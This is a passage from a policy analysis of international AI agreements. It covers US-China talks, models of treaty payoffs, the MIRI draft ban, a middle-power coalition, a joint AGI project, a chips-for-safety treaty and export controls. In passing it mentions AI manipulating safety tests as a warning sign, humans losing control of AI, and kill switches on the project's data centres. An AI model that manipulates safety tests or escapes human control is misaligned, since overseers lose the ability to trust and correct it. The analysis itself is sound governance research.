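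Their accounts match closely except for the name of the talks. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) calls them an "AI Dialogue", while the White House calls them a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, so the name doesn't mean the talks are about superintelligence as defined here. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to use the channel or what each side would tell the other.

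CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, although analysts valued the new working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating. According to The Express Tribune's headline (2026), China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI. On 11 November, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had announced the start of the dialogue.

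Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they agreed to set minimum guardrails and discussed superintelligence without settling on a definition. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Trump warned that rules could slow innovation and that Xi wanted people to stay in control of AI.

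The next day, Bessent announced a more specific understanding, saying both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither government has explained how this would work.

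None of these agreements limits how capable frontier AI may become, so they provide little evidence of whether either government would accept such a limit. A rule that keeps humans in charge of major attacks may also require little sacrifice, because each military has its own reasons to want one. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes an earlier understanding of this kind, in which each side already favoured the restraint and negotiated only the timing and context of the announcement.

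Meanwhile, the United States continued to compete. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department moved to tighten limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese users rent in overseas data centres. Bessent said the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American companies to keep their lead. If such controls raise the American chance of winning from 60 to 70 per cent, the risk needed for the United States to prefer the treaty rises from 4.9 to 7.6 per cent. But they would make China more eager for a deal.

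Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

### When governments disagree about the risk

*China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) reported after the Washington summit that Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi took a more measured tone. Public remarks are weak evidence of what governments privately believe. But if the two governments disagree about *q*, they compare the same treaty with different no-treaty baselines.

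Suppose two evenly matched states both value the treaty at 10. One thinks an AI race carries a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe, so it values the race at 14.8 and would lose 4.8 by signing. The other puts the chance at 10 per cent, so it values the race at −32 and would gain 42. Both have calculated correctly, and rewording the treaty would not remove their disagreement.

If the worried state pays the sceptical one 5, both gain by their own estimates. But if the true risk is 1 per cent, the worried state has paid for a treaty that leaves it 9.8 worse off than the race would have. A state also has a motive to understate the danger it sees, since a sceptic can demand payment for signing.

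The penalty needed to deter a state from racing alone depends on the same beliefs. It is 30 for the worried state and 84 for the sceptical one. Members that base the penalty on their own estimate of the danger may set it far too low to deter the states most likely to stay out.

An agreement could instead take effect only if the danger grows. Wagman suggests negotiating in advance which warning signs should trigger a slowdown. These could include AI doing much more AI research on its own, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate safety tests, or unusual growth in computing. A sceptical government could sign because it expects a slowdown to be needed rarely, while a worried government could sign because it expects one to be needed soon. They would have to agree on warning signs that appear early enough and that neither side can easily hide.

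Shared belief in a danger can make states accept far more intrusive rules, as Finke illustrates with nuclear weapons. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance that the Cuban Missile Crisis would lead to nuclear war at one in three or higher, and states later accepted international nuclear inspections of a kind they had never allowed before. Finke's proposal for AI assumes that signatories would take AI's risks about as seriously as governments took nuclear war in the 1960s.

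### Verdicts before signing, later and in hindsight

A treaty can be a good choice when a state signs it and a bad one two years later. Suppose an evenly matched state estimates *q* at 5 per cent. The race is worth −6 to it, so the treaty leaves it 16 better off. If safety research then cuts the risk to 1 per cent, the race is worth 14.8 and the state would gain 4.8 by ending the treaty. This doesn't show that signing was a mistake, and the treaty may even have allowed time for the research.

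Hindsight gives another verdict. The gain of 16 is an average over three possible races:

| What the race would have brought | Chance | Treaty compared with that outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Victory | 47.5% | −90 |
| Defeat | 47.5% | +70 |
| Catastrophe | 5% | +510 |

Almost half the time, the treaty prevents a victory, and a later government could complain that it left the country 90 worse off. That wouldn't show the treaty was a bad choice, just as a house that never burns down doesn't show that fire insurance was a waste of money. But insurers can count fires in other houses, while nobody can observe the race that a treaty prevented, so each government will have to keep defending the treaty with an estimate.

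Leicht thinks AI changes too fast for such bargains to last. Each time a government realises that AI matters in a new way, its priorities change and it reconsiders what it agreed to. The European Union's AI Act began as a technical law about a marginal issue, but governments reopened earlier compromises once AI became politically important, and the law nearly failed. A treaty would face the same problem with more parties, so it needs a way to adapt when an estimate changes instead of collapsing.

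### Leaving the treaty

Under Article 54 of the Vienna Convention, a state can leave a treaty as the treaty provides or with the consent of all the parties. If the treaty has no exit clause, Article 56 generally rules out withdrawal unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. Article 62 allows a state to leave after an unforeseen, fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the old circumstances were an essential basis for its consent and the change radically transforms its remaining obligations. Finke thinks Article 62 might apply if a state outside an AI treaty gained a realistic chance of overtaking its members. It would be harder to claim that this change was unforeseen if the treaty had discussed the possibility.

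Most arms treaties contain an exit clause. The 1991 START treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union allowed either party to withdraw with six months' notice if "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests. The United States used a similar clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, but many other members do not recognise the withdrawal. The Washington Naval Treaty required two years' notice but no explanation, and Japan gave notice in 1934 after several parties had violated the treaty's terms or spirit.

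For AI, Finke recommends requiring members to give four months' notice before leaving and to justify leaving by extraordinary events. The proposal assumes that NATO members and China have agreed to limit the computing power used to train an AI system, and that a state outside the agreement then obtains enough chips to train a system at that limit and starts building a data centre. The fastest construction of such a data centre so far took about four months, so a member that gave notice immediately could leave in time to stay ahead. The notice period would need to be shorter if construction became faster, and could be longer if members could reliably monitor outsiders' computing.

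Short notice also gives the remaining members less time to respond when one of the leading states leaves, so a member that has prepared quietly could gain a head start. Among 86 international agreements in an earlier study that Finke cites, about 28 per cent had notice periods of four months or less. If there were no capable outsider, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause, because the Washington Naval Treaty was relatively successful and withdrawals from nuclear treaties have been controversial.

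### Relaxing the limits

If the danger falls, members can relax the limits together instead of leaving one by one. Finke compares conditions for relaxing them by whether they track the real risk, whether members can verify them, how much control they leave to each state, and whether similar treaties have used them. None does well on all four. An expiry date is easy to verify, but companies can prepare for it whether or not AI has become safer. A period without AI incidents is weak evidence that more powerful systems would be safe, and someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an incident deliberately. An expert council might judge the danger more accurately, but governments may not want to be bound by its view.

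Finke therefore proposes deciding the conditions later while the limits are already in force:

1. The agreement lasts five years.
2. During that time, members create an organisation that proposes conditions for relaxing the limits. These must address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption.
3. If the members accept the conditions, they raise the computing limit in stages as developers and governments meet them.
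4. If they can't agree after five years, they may extend the agreement for another two years or end it.

This lets governments sign before they agree about what would make AI safe. It also gives considerable power in the fifth year to a state that wants to race. Finke's plan extends the limits only if members agree, so such a state could end them by refusing both the proposed conditions and more time. If the limits instead continued until everyone agreed to relax them, a state that benefited from them could keep them in place after the danger had passed. Finke suggests letting a subset of members approve the next stage if unanimity seems too demanding.

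Even a treaty that expires can leave both states better off. Suppose *q* is 10 per cent at first and five years of safety research reduce it to 2 per cent. An evenly matched race would then be worth 9.6 instead of −32. The gain depends on whether the research succeeds, and on whether computing and algorithms improve so much in the meantime that the later race is faster and more dangerous than the one the treaty postponed.

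## How would proposed AI agreements treat states that stay out?

Even if the United States and China agreed to limit frontier AI, more than 190 other states would have to decide whether to join. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years. A lasting limit therefore needs a way to get other states to join or to stop them from building dangerous systems. Proposals differ in whether they mainly make membership more valuable or make staying out worse.

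### A ban led by the United States and China

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction. Their draft treaty would stop anyone from building superintelligence until researchers know how to do it safely, which could take decades.

Members would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. A run of more than 10²² would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Training DeepSeek's r1 already took about four times the permitted maximum. Anyone with a cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility.

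The draft also restricts research, because better methods let developers do more with the same chips. The restricted areas listed in MIRI's *Summary* include more efficient AI chips, training spread across many sites, and methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. Work on narrow uses such as medical diagnosis could continue.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that members would give up useful AI capabilities, risk leaks of sensitive information, and impose costs on industry and financial markets. The United States would also give up its lead. In return, members could keep running existing models and own, make and trade AI chips under supervision. MIRI's proposal would also give members access to the coalition's computing clusters for beneficial uses and have wealthier members help poorer ones with money and technical support.

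The United States and China would have far more power than the other members. They would initially be the only members of the Executive Council, which would decide by consensus and could amend the treaty without anyone else's consent. By joining, a country such as Brazil would accept the original limits and any others that the two later agreed on. It could suggest amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but it would have no vote.

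### What the ban would do to outsiders

Members would refuse to sell AI chips, or the equipment for making them, to states outside the agreement. They could sell outsiders other advanced chips only with permission from the coalition's technical body. The draft counts a chip as advanced if it was made with a 28-nanometre process or better. That standard dates from around 2011 and covers the processors in ordinary smartphones, so by withholding permission the coalition could deny outsiders much more than AI chips.

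MIRI also suggests banning imports of AI services from outsiders, whose companies could otherwise undercut members' companies by ignoring the rules. If that were not enough, members could stop outsiders from renting AI chips in members' data centres or using members' AI models over the internet.

Outsiders would keep the chips they already had, but these would wear out and become obsolete. Better algorithms could make up for some of the loss. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. If outsiders kept up that pace for five years, they could reach the same capability with less than half a per cent of the computing needed now. MIRI thinks a state with few chips would take many years to cancel out the coalition's advantage this way. To slow outsiders' progress on algorithms further, members would forbid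 their citizens and companies to fund, teach or otherwise assist banned research anywhere in the world, and researchers who moved abroad to continue it would risk arrest.

Article I requires each member to assist, or at least not impede, other members' reasonable measures against outsiders, but members would not have to punish outsiders themselves. A small country could therefore join without imposing sanctions on an important trading partner, although it could not sell that partner AI chips. This makes joining easier, but it also lets members free ride on enforcement, as they can in a climate club.

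Article XII would allow force as a last resort. If there were credible evidence that a state was trying to build superintelligence, or was about to, any member could take "protective actions" against it. These would include sabotaging its AI development with cyberattacks, seizing its chips and destroying its AI hardware in military strikes. Except in emergencies, members would first have to try measures such as trade restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. They would have to keep any attack proportionate, explain it publicly and stop once the threat had ended. They could not use an attack to take territory or change a government.

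The draft defines "trying to build superintelligence" broadly, and assumes this aim whenever a developer exceeds the training limits without authorisation. A state outside the agreement could therefore become a target for training a model like r1 for ordinary commercial use.

Members would agree that other members may attack their data centres if they cheat, and would promise not to retaliate against attacks that meet the conditions. An outsider would have made no such promise, so Article XII could not by itself make an attack on it lawful. Scher and colleagues rely on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, but lawyers disagree about how far that right covers a danger that has not yet arisen. If attacking the outsider, or threatening to, violated the Charter, any treaty it signed to avoid attack would be void.

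The Executive Council would review each attack afterwards. Because it decides by consensus, the United States and China could each block a finding against itself, but other members could not.

A state that joined and then left would face stricter terms than one that never joined. It would have to give 12 months' notice and remove or disable all its monitored chip clusters, and it could still be attacked if it later tried to build superintelligence. A state that had never joined could keep its old chips until they wore out. These terms discourage members from leaving, but they also give a hesitant government a reason to delay signing.

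As in the race model, whether the ban is better than no treaty depends mostly on how dangerous AI is. Scher and colleagues consider even a 10 per cent chance of extinction unacceptable. A government that agrees with them would need little pressure to join, and would value the sanctions mainly because they restrain others. One that sees AI as an ordinary technology would expect the treaty to greatly reduce future growth, and might join only to keep its access to chips.

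### A coalition that starts without the superpowers

The United States and China may not want such a ban. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* describes what other countries could then expect. In its no-treaty baseline, the superpowers race to build superintelligence with heavy state support. The race could end in a major war if a superpower that is falling behind attacks the leader's AI programme. It could also end with humans losing control of AI or with one superpower gaining a decisive advantage over everyone else.

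Middle powers, which have considerable wealth or influence but little chance of winning the race, could do little about any of these outcomes alone. One option is to ally with a superpower and hope it wins, which the paper calls the "Vassal's Wager". Even if the ally won, avoided a war and kept control of its AI, it could later violate the middle power's sovereignty, and the middle power would have no recourse.

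Chatham House, a British think tank, takes a more favourable view of such alliances. The United Arab Emirates depends on American technology, but the United States values it as a partner because its investments reinforce American dominance. Chatham House thinks aligning with a superpower can be the most rational choice for a state with acute security threats or little technical capacity, although it limits the state's freedom to act independently. This argument is stronger if AI remains one important technology among many, because a superpower with superintelligence might no longer need its partners' money.

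Under a proposal from the researchers who described the Vassal's Wager, middle powers would start an agreement themselves. It would take effect once its members had at least 20 per cent each of world GDP and world population. The European Union, Japan and India could together meet both conditions. Like a minimum number of ratifications, the threshold protects early members from confronting the superpowers while the coalition is still weak.

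Members would accept inspections and limits like those in the MIRI draft. They would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders, and imports of AI services from them. If an outsider carried out increasingly dangerous AI research, the members would respond together, first with tighter export controls, then with targeted sanctions, a broad embargo and finally complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, they would claim a right to use force in self-defence.

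The plan relies on participation sanctions, which penalize states that stay out, to bring in the superpowers. Staying out would become more expensive as the coalition grew, and if one superpower joined, the other would be almost completely isolated. But the penalties might come too late. A government that believed it was two years from superintelligence might accept enormous economic losses for a chance of permanent dominance.

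### Could the United States pick off the members?

The United States could also retaliate against members one by one. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) predicts American pressure even on a much more modest coalition that would only try to preserve its members' choices in areas such as industrial AI. The United States could attach conditions to chip licences, tighten the terms of cloud contracts, or use its security relationships to discourage countries from taking part.

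Recent events make this plausible. In June 2026, an American directive required the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most advanced models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until the government lifted the controls. In August, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter about Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure AI supply chains and includes Japan, South Korea and the European Union. Under the draft, countries could not combine membership with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with American ones. It was unclear whether the department would send the letter.

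Suppose a coalition has ten members, each of which would lose $5 billion by leaving, and the United States can inflict an $8 billion loss on any member it targets. The first target is $3 billion better off leaving, and the United States can then target the next. If the members share the loss equally, however, targeting one costs each of them only $0.8 billion, so none has reason to leave. The United States would have to target seven at once to raise each member's share to $5.6 billion, which is more than the $5 billion a member would lose by leaving.

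But members could free ride on this arrangement too. The coalition could instead heavily penalize members that leave under pressure, though this would make governments more cautious about joining.

Middle powers also have some leverage. Brookings points out that the American AI industry depends on lithography machines, high-bandwidth memory and other equipment from Europe, Japan and South Korea. It advises against using this dependence as a weapon, because doing so would provoke the confrontation middle powers want to avoid. But a coalition that wanted to force the superpowers to stop would probably have to use it.

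The members' beliefs may matter most. If a government thinks that even the best outcome of the AI race would end its independence, it may decide that American tariffs are worth enduring. A government that joined mainly for commercial reasons would have little reason to endure them.

### A joint project that pays outsiders

The philosopher William MacAskill suggests that countries build advanced AI together instead of banning it. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets out a tentative plan based on Intelsat, an international organisation founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. The project would develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people, and eventually superintelligence.

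The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and four countries important to the chip industry: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity and the other founders 15 per cent between them. Later members, possibly including China, could buy 23 per cent. The last 10 per cent would be reserved for all countries in good standing.

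A country could be in good standing without joining the project. It would have to refrain from attacking members, and it would need permission to train models with more than 10²⁷ operations. In return, it would receive a share of the profits, access to some of the project's models, the right to trade in AI products and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. Members would stop all AI-related trade with a country that broke these conditions. MacAskill wants states outside the project to benefit so that they have less reason to steal its models or neglect safety to compete.

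Small countries would receive the most per person from the reserved shares, because half would be divided equally among countries and half according to population. If the project made 1 trillion dollars a year, and 200 countries with 8 billion people qualified, a country of 50 million people would receive about 560 million dollars, or 11 dollars per person. A country of one million would receive about 256 dollars per person. AGI might earn much more than 1 trillion dollars a year, but a large poor country whose workers lost their jobs to AI could still end up worse off than it is today.

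MacAskill mainly compares the project with a future in which the United States develops AGI without other governments. Against that baseline, the project would give other countries money and some influence. The founders could all shut down its data centres with kill switches, which would make it harder for the United States to take over the project. But compared with a working ban on superintelligence, the project would leave other countries better off only if it were safe enough. It would fund larger training runs than would otherwise happen, and MacAskill accepts that this would speed up AI development.

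The United States would gain money, foreign talent and a secure supply of chips. Its allies could also threaten to withhold chip-making equipment or sell it to China instead. MacAskill thinks these threats might not need to be very credible, because the plan would require little of the United States, which could decide most questions alone. Major decisions, however, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The terms that make the plan acceptable to Washington therefore also limit how much it protects everyone else.

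China could buy a stake or remain in good standing, but either way it would have much less control than the United States. It might accept this if it expected to lose the race or feared a catastrophe. Otherwise, it would probably see the project as a way to keep China permanently in second place.

Middle powers might also want protection that does not depend on votes. A separate article from Forethought advises them to build up industries that complement powerful AI, such as robotics and semiconductors, and make sure any superintelligence would refuse to crush them.

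### Chips in return for safety rules

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. An international agency would check whether each country regulated frontier AI properly. Members would export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to countries that passed. The agreement would not permanently cap AI capabilities, but members would promise not to use their chips for excessively risky training.

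Only a few governments would need to enforce this, because companies in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea control the most important steps in making these chips. Belfield expects these governments to cooperate because they would not want to supply a "compute haven", a country that uses weak safety rules to attract AI companies, as a tax haven uses low taxes. The restriction would also be narrower than the one in the MIRI draft. Belfield and co-authors estimate that fewer than one in 400,000 chips is a most advanced AI chip.

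Whether the agreement is an offer or a threat depends on which chips a country can buy without it. The United States already restricts chip sales to China, so the agreement would give China a way to regain access. For a country that can already import the chips, such as Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates, it would add a new condition on that access. Belfield expects such countries to object, much as critics of the nuclear treaty object that it allows only some states to have nuclear weapons.

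Belfield thinks the agency would more likely consist of American allies without China, partly because of fears of Chinese espionage. That weakens the offer to China, because China would gain nothing by adopting the rules if the agency would refuse to certify it anyway.

### Sharing benefits with poorer countries

A ban on chip exports puts little pressure on a poor country that could not afford many chips anyway, so proposals need to offer it something. MIRI's proposal offers computing access and technical help, and MacAskill's offers a share of the profits. Belfield's proposed agency would have a mandate to spread AI's benefits as well as monitor its dangers, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear power.

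Companies could also make such promises. Under the "windfall clause" that Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, AI companies would commit in advance to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. The clause would not require a treaty, but it would give poor countries no particular reason to sign one unless governments made the payments conditional on membership.

A country has reason to join only if the benefits are worth more than what it could get outside. According to Brookings, countries can already get Chinese models close to the frontier at very low cost, because the developers publish them for anyone to run. A poor country might lose little by staying out of an American-led scheme. It would have more reason to join if members offered something scarcer, such as computing power, electricity or trained staff.

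MacAskill's plan largely avoids rewarding countries for threatening to misbehave, because a country with no AI programme qualifies on the same terms as one that gives up its programme. The drawback is that a country with a promising programme receives no extra compensation for stopping.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that rival powers can restrain one another without a treaty. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after mutual assured destruction in nuclear strategy. If one state tries to gain dominance through AI, its rivals can sabotage the project. They might begin with covert cyberattacks and eventually bomb data centres if those failed. A state that expects sabotage has less reason to try.

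If this account is right, the no-treaty baseline is a tense standoff instead of an unrestrained race. A treaty would then add less, because fear of sabotage would already provide much of the restraint. Its main benefit would be reducing the risk of war. Suppose the standoff carries a 3 per cent chance of a war that would cost a state 500 billion dollars, and the treaty would remove that risk. If the two are otherwise equally good for the state, the treaty is worth 15 billion dollars more than the standoff, before subtracting the cost of inspections and limits.

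*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* predicts a much worse outcome from similar assumptions, because rivals who see that the leader will soon be unbeatable are likely to attack while they still can. The two accounts differ mainly over whether the leader would back down in time. The leader might not back down if it doubted the threat, or if it and its rivals disagreed about how much progress was too much. Deterrence could also fail if the leader hid its progress.

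A state would face the threat of sabotage for seeking dominance whether or not it had refused to join a treaty, so the threat is not a participation sanction. It protects only the interests of states strong enough to carry it out. A poor country would have no say in when to attack but could suffer from the resulting war. Article XII of the MIRI draft would keep a similar threat but add conditions for using it.

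### Do chip export controls help to get a deal?

The United States introduced broad controls on sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, mainly to limit its AI capabilities. The controls also affect bargaining because they worsen China's prospects without a deal. That makes a deal that lifts them look better, just as sanctions relief made the nuclear deal look better for Iran.

Suppose the controls cost China 20 billion dollars and a treaty's limits on AI would cost it 12 billion. If the treaty lifts the controls, China is 8 billion better off signing. This advantage disappears if smuggling and domestic production cut the cost of the controls to 10 billion. Doubts like Iran's about whether the relief will last could also eliminate it.

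Strict limits on AI also make the relief less valuable. Under the MIRI draft, China could use imported chips for little beyond running existing models and work unrelated to AI. The United States would therefore have more to offer in return for a moderate limit than for a near-total ban.

The United States is tightening the controls. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department's new rule on overseas access to advanced computing took effect on 19 November, the day of the Shenzhen meeting. Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* (2026) linked the announcement to Trump's preparations for the talks. The timing is consistent with an attempt to gain leverage, but the rule has not yet led to any limits on frontier AI.

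Restricted chips have also got past the controls. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, estimate that restricted Nvidia chips with a total power demand of more than 1.5 gigawatts ended up in China. For comparison, Belfield describes an Amazon data-centre campus with a capacity of 0.96 gigawatts. American politicians are paying attention. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December (ABC News, *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy*, 2026), and Nanos and colleagues expect more legislation.

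One objection to using the controls as leverage is that they encourage China to build its own chip industry. In 2024, Belfield accepted that they had this effect but thought Chinese self-sufficiency was years if not decades away. A year later, Scher and colleagues noted that China had an emerging supply chain that produced some notable AI chips, and MIRI described its progress as slow. China has meanwhile developed models close to the frontier. This shows that the controls have not kept it far behind, but not how much further it would have got without them.

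Another objection is that the controls reduce trust. In 2025, the United States began requiring licences for sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, then later reversed the decision. A government that can change its policy so quickly could also restore controls soon after China accepted limits on AI. If Washington values the controls mainly for keeping China behind, it will also be reluctant to give them up in a deal.

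The two sides may also disagree about timing. If Chinese chips improve each year, the United States can get the most in return for lifting the controls by doing so early. China has a reason to wait, because it expects to have a better alternative later. Smuggling gives it another reason, because it reduces what China loses by waiting.

### Comparing the proposals

The table compares joining each agreement with its no-treaty alternative and with staying out while others join. R marks a verdict that depends on how dangerous AI is, and S marks one that depends mostly on sanctions. The no-treaty alternative is an AI race for the first two proposals, an American project for the third and today's export controls for the fourth. The poor country has no frontier AI and few advanced chips.

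| Proposal | Compared with | United States | China | Middle power | Poor country |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban led by the superpowers | No treaty | Gains if the danger outweighs its lead (R) | Gains if the danger is high or it expects to lose the race (R) | Gains if it fears a catastrophe or domination (R) | Gains if the danger outweighs the loss of better AI (R) |
| | Staying out | Better inside only if racing alone is too dangerous (R) | Better inside if the danger is high or losing chips hurts enough (R, S) | Better inside, mainly to keep its chips (S) | Better inside if it receives enough aid |
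| Middle-power coalition | No treaty | Gains if the danger outweighs its lead (R) | Gains if the danger is high or it expects to lose the race (R) | Gains if the danger outweighs the cost of retaliation (R) | Gains if the danger outweighs the loss of better AI (R) |
| | Staying out | Better inside if the coalition is large enough to hurt it (S) | Better inside if the coalition is large enough to hurt it (S) | Depends on whose penalties are heavier (S) | Depends on which side it trades with more (S) |
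| Joint AGI project | No treaty | Gains money and chips but gives up some control | Gains if it fears a race or expects to lose one (R) | Gains profits and some influence | Gains a small share of profits |
| | Staying out | No project without it | Better to accept the training limit than lose AI trade (S) | Better inside if it wants votes and chips | Can stay out and still share the profits |
| Secure Chips Agreement | No treaty | Gains if foreign AI is dangerous enough to justify the checks (R) | Gains chips, but only if the agency certifies it | Loses if it can already buy chips freely, unless the danger is high (R) | Little change |
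| | Staying out | Better inside if shared rules reduce the danger enough (R) | Better inside if the agency certifies it (S) | Better inside, to keep buying chips (S) | Little change |
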